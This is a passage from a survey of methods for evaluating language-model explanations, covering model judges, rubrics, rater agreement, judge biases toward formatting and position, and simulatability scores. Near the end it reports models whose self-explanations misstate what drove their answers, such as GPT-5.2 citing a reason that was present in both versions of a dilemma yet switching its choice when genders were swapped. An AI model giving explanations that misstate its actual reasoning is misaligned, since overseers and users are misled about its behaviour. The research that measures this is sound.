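| Uncertainty alone | 65% | 58% |
| All five features | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 56% | 52% |
| People | 95% | 91% |

The best single result was 77%, for GPT-3.5's explanations on COPA. IBE-Eval's choices also correlated with people's at 0.64, compared with 0.31 for the GPT-3.5 judge. The human choices came from only two raters, both among the paper's authors, who judged 100 pairs of explanations.

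Consistency was almost useless because the models could write logically valid explanations for wrong answers too. But the wrong answers needed slightly longer proofs and more new concepts. Adding the two parsimony measures, one at a time, raised average accuracy across the six tests from 53% to 67%. Coherence then added about three points, and uncertainty two or three more.

Dalal and colleagues call uncertainty the strongest predictor. It was the best single feature on COPA, but concept drift was slightly better on e-CARE. Uncertainty adds little to the combined score partly because it comes last in the order, after the other features have already identified many of the same explanations.

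Simplicity and coherence are traditional standards for choosing the best explanation, but hedged wording is not. Hedging probably works as a feature because a model hedges more when explaining an answer that it rates as less likely. The feature may therefore detect the model's low confidence in the answer instead of faults in the explanation. Penalizing hedges also conflicts with the clinical scale, which gives credit for stating the limits of a causal claim. If an answer told the council that the crash figures "might partly reflect" how much salt richer councils use, it would lose marks for its caution.

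Inference to the best explanation also fits some questions better than others. When the question asks for a cause, the two answers are rival explanations of the same event, which is the case Harman had in mind, but when it asks for an effect, they are rival predictions. On COPA, IBE-Eval was more accurate with two of the three models on effect questions, where the philosophical idea fits less well, than on cause questions.

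IBE-Eval doesn't check facts, so an explanation with false steps can pass the logic test. Averaging can also hide one weak step among several strong ones. The measure of proof depth is flawed too, because depth is 0 when the solver finds no proof, which makes a failed explanation look simpler than any successful one. The consistency score can offset this in the combined method, but proof depth isn't safe to use alone.

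### Scoring e-CARE explanations in 2026

Salimi and colleagues scored e-CARE explanations with CEQ, BLEU and ROUGE, but relied mainly on a model as judge. They gave 11 models 500 causal links from the e-CARE questions that ask for a cause. Each model had to name the underlying property, rule or definition in one short sentence. Gemini 3 Flash then judged 250 of each model's explanations.

The judge's instructions define a valid explanation as a plausible general principle, property, mechanism or condition that makes the causal link understandable. An explanation is invalid if it is irrelevant, contradictory, factually wrong or too vague, or if it only restates the cause and effect. The judge must ignore whether the wording matches a reference. It returns a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason.

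These criteria cover the main gaps in the formulas. Under them, "Heat passes quickly through this metal" should pass and "Copper blocks heat" should fail. The judge still has to apply them correctly, which means distinguishing an explanation from a statement that is merely true. Models had difficulty with this same task in CLEAR-3K.

| Model | Judged valid | CEQ | BLEU | Chose the right cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
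| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.6% | 0.045 | 19.7 | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.6% | 0.056 | 26.4 | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0% | 0.051 | 26.7 | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.0% | 0.052 | 26.2 | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6% | 0.056 | 27.2 | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 0.038 | 22.6 | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.4% | 0.061 | 28.7 | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 0.057 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 26.1 | 84.2% |
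| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 0.058 | 27.6 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 0.071 | 32.4 | 88.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the models chose between two causes. The survey gives a human figure of 92% for comparison.

GPT-5.4 has the highest CEQ and BLEU, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B have the most valid explanations. They lead GPT-5.4 by only five explanations out of 250, which may be due to chance. Most of the larger models are above 90%, so the test can't reliably separate them.

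Across all 11 models, validity has a correlation of about 0.67 with CEQ and 0.77 with BLEU, so BLEU looks more useful here than it did for individual explanations. But both correlations come mostly from the weakest models, which did badly on every measure. Among the seven models with more than 90% valid explanations, higher CEQ or BLEU scores don't go with higher validity.

Salimi and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with those in other papers, because they used different examples than Du and colleagues did and had to recreate the CEQ calculation. A direct comparison would rank GPT-2, with a CEQ of 0.105 in 2022, above GPT-5.4, with 0.071, although people judged only a fifth of GPT-2's explanations valid. The validity figures aren't comparable either, because people gave the ratings in 2022 and a model gave them in 2026.

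Anyone who uses this judge should first test it on cases that the formulas score wrongly, including correct explanations in unusual words and false ones in familiar words, such as "Copper is a poor thermal conductor". They should also run the judge on the human-written references to see how many it accepts.

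## Rating explanations with rubrics, people and model judges

Salimi and colleagues used a model judge that rated each explanation only as valid or invalid. An "invalid" verdict doesn't show whether the explanation was false, irrelevant or too hard to follow. A rubric has a criterion for each of these problems, so raters can record which ones they find.

### Building a rubric

Raters need to know the question, who will read the explanation and what the reader wants it for. Each criterion should cover one thing. If raters are asked whether an answer is "clear and accurate", two of them may both say no for different reasons.

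Raters may not judge separate criteria independently. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to rate 30 explanations of how someone could get a different decision from a computer, for example by earning more. People rated each explanation on eight measures, including feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. Ratings on all the measures except complexity and fairness rose and fell together. The researchers think people graded each explanation as a whole. Having raters score every answer on one criterion before they start on the next may help.

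Yes-or-no criteria are simple to apply but treat a small fault and a serious one alike. Graded scores keep more detail, but raters need to know what separates a 3 from a 4. The best score can also be in the middle of the scale. Domnich and colleagues, for example, scored complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. An average can mislead on such a scale, because one explanation at −2 and another at 2 average to 0.

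Anchors are examples that show raters what earns each score. These would suit the question of why a bridge ices before the road, for a reader who is a driver:

| Criterion | Yes | No | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant? | "The bridge loses heat from below." | "Slow down when you see ice." | Never |
| Can a driver follow it? | "Cold air flows under the bridge." | "Convective loss at the soffit exceeds subgrade flux." | Never |
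| Is it free of padding? | The answer gives the reason once. | The answer gives the same reason three times. | Never |
| Are its figures right? | "Water freezes at 0°C." | "Water freezes at 4°C." | The answer gives no figures and the question doesn't need any. |

The contrast scoring rule and the clinical causal scale can supply two graded criteria to go with these.

The total depends on how the evaluator counts "not applicable" ratings. An answer that contains no figures but passes the other three criteria gets 75% if the evaluator counts "not applicable" as a failure, and 100% if the evaluator leaves that criterion out. Leaving it out is fairer, since a driver doesn't need figures. But it also favours answers that avoid checkable claims, so the evaluator should report how often raters used the option.

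### Two published rubrics

Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, based their rubric on the ones teachers use to mark essays. They tried it on CUBE, a collection of about 26,000 explanations in which people and six language models justified their answers to multiple-choice questions. The rubric defines three types of explanation, each of which adds something to the one before. Raters work through them in order:

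1. **Commentary.** Does the explanation state a choice and a reason for it? If not, rating stops. If so, is it grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent? A single "no" makes it a bad commentary, and rating stops.
2. **Justification.** Does it also give evidence? If not, it is a good commentary. If the evidence is implausible, it is a bad justification.
3. **Argument.** Does it also use emotional appeals or qualifiers to persuade? If so, it is a good argument only if the writer's stance is clear.

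Raters get examples of acceptable and unacceptable explanations. The people and models who write the explanations don't see the rubric, so they can't tailor their answers to it.

Two experts and GPT-4o rated 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o alone rated another 4,140. When a model's explanation was a bad commentary, it was nearly always because it wasn't concise. For example, one question described someone trying to make Luke eat his dinner by mentioning starving children. The explanation correctly identified an appeal to emotion, but first repeated what was for dinner. Bad explanations by people were more often incoherent.

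Because rating stops at the first failure, a wordy explanation with sound evidence gets the same label as a wordy one with absurd evidence. The rubric also has no separate check on causal claims, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning.

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, designed a rubric for one kind of question, why a computer program failed a test. A good answer traces the failure back to the fault in the code. The rubric has six yes-or-no criteria:

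| Criterion | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Readable | A formula, which must put the text at US grade 12 or below |
| Identifies the problem | A model judge |
| Gives a coherent causal chain | A model judge |
| Suggests concrete next steps | A model judge |
| Refers to the code | A program, which must count at least two references to lines or functions |
| Brief | A model judge |

The program that counts references can't tell whether they point to the right lines.

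Here the score is the number of criteria passed, so every fault counts equally. An explanation that blames the wrong part of the program and has no coherent causal chain still scores 4 if it is short and readable, mentions two lines of code and suggests a concrete change. A correct explanation with a sound causal chain and a useful suggestion scores only 3 if it is long and hard to read and cites no lines. An evaluator can avoid ranking the wrong explanation higher by reporting the criteria separately, as Porbeck and colleagues recommend, or by requiring a pass on the causal criteria.

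### Whether higher scores went with better repairs

Porbeck and colleagues also checked whether their scores predicted successful repairs. For each of 12 bugs, they gave three models different combinations of information, such as the code, the error message and the failed test. Each model explained the bug, scored its own explanation and then tried to repair the program with the explanation as input. A repair succeeded if the program now passed the test it had failed.

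These are the success rates when the explanation drew on three kinds of information:

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31% | 35% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 42% | 38% | 71% |

Higher scores went with better repairs. The result was similar when the explanation drew on two kinds of information, but with only one kind the gaps shrank to between 11 and 14 percentage points and weren't statistically significant. Scores for the problem, the causal chain and the next steps predicted success better than scores for readability, brevity or references to the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have done worse with a low-scoring explanation than with none.

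This doesn't prove that good explanations caused the better repairs. Some bugs are probably easier both to explain and to fix, and each quarter mixes explanations of different bugs. The significance tests also treat thousands of attempts as independent, although they all concern the same 12 bugs. A stronger test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring explanations of the same bug.

### Measuring agreement between raters

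If two raters often disagree, the scores depend heavily on who gave them. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which the raters agree. Some of that agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Rater A: no** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
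| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes 70% of the time. If they gave verdicts at random at that rate, both would say yes on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the answers and both would say no on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58.

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

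These raters disagree 20 times in 100, about half the 42 expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with graded scores and more than two raters.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference to Porbeck and colleagues' results. They asked 12 people to rate 24 explanations and compared the ratings with the verdicts of three model judges. They report high agreement on the causal chain, where the judges agreed with people 71% to 77% of the time. But people passed 78% of the explanations and the judges passed 88% to 98%, so chance would produce about as much agreement. Kappa works out to within 0.02 of zero for all three judges. On next steps, Grok-4.1-fast agreed with people 90% of the time because it passed everything and people passed 90%.

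The judges may still be better than this suggests. The paper's figures on how people split imply that each of the 24 explanations was passed on the causal chain by at least half of the raters. None was a clear failure, so the comparison can't show whether the judges would catch one. Comparisons of judges with people should include plenty of bad explanations.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report agreement of 0.86 between their two experts on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the detailed criteria. These figures aren't comparable with kappa, because the measure behind them was designed for the rubric and penalises some disagreements more than others. Agreement on the type was also easier to reach because most of the explanations were justifications.

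Low agreement among raters can mean that a criterion is vague or that people want different things. In Porbeck and colleagues' study, people found brevity the hardest criterion to judge, and the 12 raters never all agreed on it for any of the 24 explanations. Showing raters an example of an explanation that is just short enough might help, but some disagreement would probably remain.

### How closely model judges match people

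*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions. Five people rated each one on eight criteria, including whether it was factual, whether it contained unnecessary information and whether it clearly showed the difference between the possible answers.

The researchers then replaced one of the five people at random with a model and measured agreement again. Agreement mostly stayed the same or rose with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B, but it fell on all except three criteria with the smaller Gemma 2 27B. The larger models therefore agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

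Matching the majority was harder. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority's. The highest correlation on any criterion was 0.93, for showing the difference between the answers. That criterion doesn't require the difference to be a true cause, so an answer that says a warning sign caused the ice could pass it. No model's correlation was above 0.54 on unnecessary information.

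Adding a model to a small group of human raters helped only a little. The ratings of three people correlated at 0.89 with those of the full group, compared with 0.83 for two people and a model. With three or more people, adding a model made almost no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing people entirely and suggest using models for early filtering and people for the final evaluation.

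Domnich and colleagues tested whether models could predict people's average ratings as low, medium or high. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4 reached 63% without training, and the best models reached 85% after training on some of the ratings. The 85% overstates how well the models predict ratings of new explanations, because they had already seen other ratings of the same explanations and most of the measures are positively correlated. The best trained model reached 81% on explanations it hadn't seen.

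That model had the most difficulty with trust, the measure closest to a causal claim. The study defined trust as believing that the suggested change would bring about the desired result. On new explanations, the model was right 50% of the time both before and after training. This is weak evidence because there were only six new explanations, but it is a reason to check a judge's causal ratings separately.

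More recent judges also vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on pairs of answers. On MT-Bench, where judges try to match people's preferences, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them.

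On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that agrees with people's preferences may therefore be poor at spotting errors. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so some of these judges might do better in normal use.

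An evaluator can also read the reasons a judge gives for its verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, inspected the explanations of three judges whose tasks included detecting harmful or untrue text. Up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B were high quality, compared with 80% to 86% for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, whose explanations were often too general or didn't match its verdict.

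These explanations can reveal that a judge has misunderstood its task. But they are self-explanations, so even a sensible one may misstate what led to the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber found that asking the same model to review its first verdict made results worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

### Order, length and formatting

A model judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when they repeated a question, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But across pairs of answers shown in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Detecting this bias requires swapping the two answers, because repeating the question in the same order leaves their positions unchanged.

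The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found clear preferences in some of the same models by using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In others, the content was the same but one answer was in plain prose and the other used markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so an unbiased judge would score 0:

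| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies measured different things. The answers that Norman and colleagues used differed in many ways besides length, which could hide a length preference that appears when the content is the same. Soumik's test comes closer to measuring whether padding an explanation would raise its score, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

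Formatting had a larger effect than length for every model judge except Llama. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average, so easier reading may not fully explain the judges' preference.

Soumik reduced bias by having the judge score five criteria, reason step by step and give a verdict, then repeat the process with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not significant. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the criteria.

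In both studies, judges chose between answers, whereas a rubric usually scores one answer at a time. To adapt the method, an evaluator can pad or reformat some explanations without changing their meaning, then check whether the scores change. The same approach works for fluency. Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 500 explanations solely to make them more fluent, because well-written explanations usually score highly on everything else. If a rewrite like this raises an explanation's accuracy score, the judge is probably rewarding style.

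### Whether an explanation suits its reader

A clarity rating depends on the reader. For *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 why-questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked GPT-4 to explain the answers to adults with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education.

In one study, people acting as teachers judged which of the three levels each explanation suited, without knowing the intended level. Across 400 questions, their majority verdict matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the explanations seemed to be at high-school level. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also picked explanations for each level from websites, and these matched the intended level 79% of the time.

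In another study, people at each level of education judged whether explanations told them something new and connected with what they already knew. They found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suited to their needs than those from websites. The gap was larger for readers with a high-school or graduate education. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may adapt better.

Readability formulas were little help in judging whether an explanation suited its readers. GPT-4 wrote longer explanations with harder words for more educated readers, but the grade-level scores of these explanations often overlapped with those written for other readers. An explanation could therefore pass Porbeck and colleagues' grade 12 test and still be unsuitable for its audience. It is safer to ask people from that audience what they think of the explanation and to check what they understood.

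### Why ratings cannot show faithfulness

Ratings can show whether an explanation is clear, relevant and apparently sound. Raters who know the subject, or who check sources, can also judge whether it is true. But even they can't tell from the text alone whether a model's explanation of its own output is faithful.

Two models could give the driver identical explanations even if one model's answer depends on heat loss and the other always picks the first option. A rater would have to give both explanations the same score, however good the rubric.

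Readers can spot some unfaithful explanations from the text. One of Brassard and colleagues' criteria is which answer the explanation supports. If a model answers "the road" but its explanation argues for the bridge, they take the mismatch as a sign that the explanation doesn't reflect how the model chose. A match doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a model can easily write an argument for an answer it reached some other way. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left fidelity out of their rubric because it concerns the internal workings of models.

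One reply is that usefulness to readers is a legitimate aim in itself. A student who asks why the sky is blue wants to understand the sky, and a programmer wants the program to work. Neither needs to know how the model arrived at its explanation, as long as the explanation is true and they can follow it.

This is a good reply when the question is about the world. But the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that evaluators should judge usefulness by what readers can do afterwards, such as answer a new question or repair a program, rather than by how competent readers feel.

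The reply is weaker when readers use an explanation to decide how much to trust the model. The driver who reads a convincing account of heat loss may assume the model will also be right about the next bridge, but that doesn't follow if the model's answer depended on something other than heat loss.

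## Testing whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do

Raters can't distinguish between two models that give the driver the same sentence about heat loss, but changing the question can reveal a difference. If a model's answer depends on heat loss, someone who has read its explanation should be able to predict how it will answer when the heat loss is different. Simulatability measures how accurate these predictions are.

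In the bridge example, an observer sees the driver's question, the model's answer ("the bridge") and a changed question: "Will a bridge with thick insulation underneath or an ordinary bridge ice first?" The observer predicts how the model will answer the changed question. The observer then reads the model's explanation, that a bridge loses heat from above and below while the ground warms the road, and predicts again. Insulation reduces the heat loss from below, so a reader of the explanation would expect "the ordinary bridge". Finally, the evaluator asks the model the changed question.

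A model that relies on heat loss will answer "the ordinary bridge", as the observer expected. A model that always picks the first-named option will answer "the insulated bridge", and its explanation will have misled the observer. The evaluator doesn't need to know which bridge would really ice first, because the observer is predicting the model's answer.

If the changed question named the ordinary bridge first, both models would give the same answer and the test couldn't distinguish them. Many observers would also guess "the ordinary bridge" without reading the explanation, so the explanation deserves credit only for the improvement over their first prediction.

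### The 2023 version

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe *Do Models Explain Themselves?* as the first work to test free-form explanations this way. In their simplest example, a model outputs the explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on choosing which of two replies people preferred. For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten changed versions of the original question. On StrategyQA, three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each new question, using their own knowledge only where the explanation left a gap. The researchers dropped any question if the explanation implied no answer. They would probably drop "Will an insulated bridge or the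 road ice first?", because insulation reduces the heat loss from below but doesn't put warm ground under the bridge.

The remaining questions give two scores:

Precision = (questions where the model's answer matched the inferred one) / (all remaining questions)

Generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of remaining questions)

If eight questions remain and the model gives the expected answer to six, precision is 75%. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to a wider variety of questions. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly", but it is false, and its precision falls if the model correctly answers that penguins can't fly.

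| Task | GPT-3.5, explanation before answer | GPT-3.5, explanation after | GPT-4, explanation before answer | GPT-4, explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing the preferred reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues consider the StrategyQA precision low, since guessing would be right about half the time. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

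Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012, compared with 0.388 between two raters' plausibility scores). This is direct evidence that a convincing explanation can give readers the wrong idea of a model. Precision could also detect bad explanations. On StrategyQA, it fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when a model had to argue for the answer it had rejected.

These figures are out of date, because much stronger models have replaced both of the ones tested. The study also didn't test how well observers predicted without the explanation, so we can't tell how many of the correct predictions they would have made anyway.

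### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, include that comparison in a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers predict 70% of a model's answers correctly without its explanations and 79% with them. NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. In 100 predictions, errors fall from 30 to 21, a net reduction of 30%. The reduction is net because an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means observers predicted less accurately with the explanations than without them.

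Dividing by the room for improvement helps compare models that are easy to predict with ones that are hard to predict. But the score becomes unstable when predictions are already mostly correct. A rise in accuracy from 96% to 97% gives an NSG of 0.25, although only one more prediction in 100 is correct.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who may leave their jobs, and bank customers. Software turned each record into a short description, and the model had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. The changed question described another record from the same table that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Five models,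 most of them fairly small, acted as observers, four of which were also among the 18 tested.

This table shows ten of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five observers made the wrong prediction.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
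| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

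Explanations from all 18 models helped predict what the models would do, with NSG between 11% and 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

Even with the best explanations, nearly two-thirds of the prediction errors remained. Some were unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers asked two models the same questions repeatedly and estimated that a perfect observer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were less than half of these estimates.

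NSG also varied widely between topics. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened with about 15% of explanations from the smallest model and 6% to 9% of those from the commercial models. An explanation can meet this definition even if the observers would have been wrong without it, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

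In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car with failed brakes should continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. A reader would expect the same choice whoever was in the car. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

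GPT-5.2 gave a contrastive explanation, a reason for continuing rather than swerving, but that reason was equally present in both versions, so it can't explain why the choice changed. The models answered each question only once in the main experiment, so a single reversal could be chance. However, two models from different companies switched in the same direction, which is some evidence that it wasn't.

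### Explanations from other models

An explanation might help an observer predict what a model will do simply because it contains sensible thoughts about the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If explanations help only for this reason, the replacements should help just as much.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
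|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations worked better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. When the question was changed to give her a higher degree and more time at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly after reading its own explanation, and incorrectly after reading the other model's.

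Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Models' explanations of their own decisions had a statistically significant but small advantage over other models' explanations, which achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the reported NSG therefore doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself.

### Why older tests lose their signal

Many earlier tests of faithfulness put a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint when the model follows it. Others look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues argue that both kinds of test depend on weaknesses that disappear as models improve. They call this the vanishing signal problem. If a model follows the hint in only two answers out of 1,000, the test provides evidence about only those two explanations.

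The same thing can happen when the driver reverses "bridge" and "road". A strong model will probably answer "the bridge" both times, which doesn't show that its explanation about heat is faithful. Simulation tests avoid this problem by changing facts that should affect the answer. Even a better model should then change its answer, which gives the observer something to predict.

The argument is convincing for hints that models have learned to resist. But older tests remain useful for weaknesses that persist in strong models. In Chinese, for example, GPT-5.2 is still sensitive to the position of the correct option.

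Simulation tests could also become less informative if observers get so good at predicting answers that they don't need the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five observers, predicted 79.4% of answers correctly without explanations and 84.2% with them, an NSG of about 23%. For Qwen 3 32B, the weakest, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 34%. The test therefore needs questions on which the model's answer isn't obvious. The table-based datasets are suitable because no model averaged above 68% accuracy on them. The driver's original question would be a poor choice, since anyone who knows about icy bridges can guess what a good model will say.

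### People as observers

Mayne and colleagues used only models as observers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed StrategyQA questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Models wrote some of the changed questions freely, while other questions followed fixed rules, such as replacing "car" with "sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" or adding a relevant fact.

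People's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is an NSG of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from looking at the same question twice, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is still a reason not to judge an explanation by how confident it makes people.

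People's notes on their predictions show that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the changed question. Explanations could also distract people. One person had correctly predicted an answer about police officers, then read that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The person decided that the model would call police work dangerous and switched to the wrong prediction.

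Hong and Roth also used two model judges as observers. Explanations raised the weaker judge's score by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. These gains aren't directly comparable with people's, because a judge could decline to predict an answer if it had too little information. Part of the improvement may have come from the judges declining less often when they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A high score with model observers is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

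### Comparing explanations from different sources

The test measures only whether an explanation helps observers predict what the model will do, so it can compare a model's own explanations with those from other sources. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) included feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected an answer. Software finds these parts by altering parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. They then put the results into words, with a phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" before the most influential sentences from the input.

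Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages in their own words, or replied that the passage didn't contain the answer. The changed question was another question about the same passage, and GPT-5-mini acted as the observer. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly, as a range across the three models.

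| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's own explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The most influential sentence helped predict the model's answers more than the explanation that the model wrote after answering. Rewriting the attribution in better prose removed most of its benefit for prediction. Much of the gain from chain of thought carried over between models. Llama 3 8B's reasoning raised exact predictions by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers.

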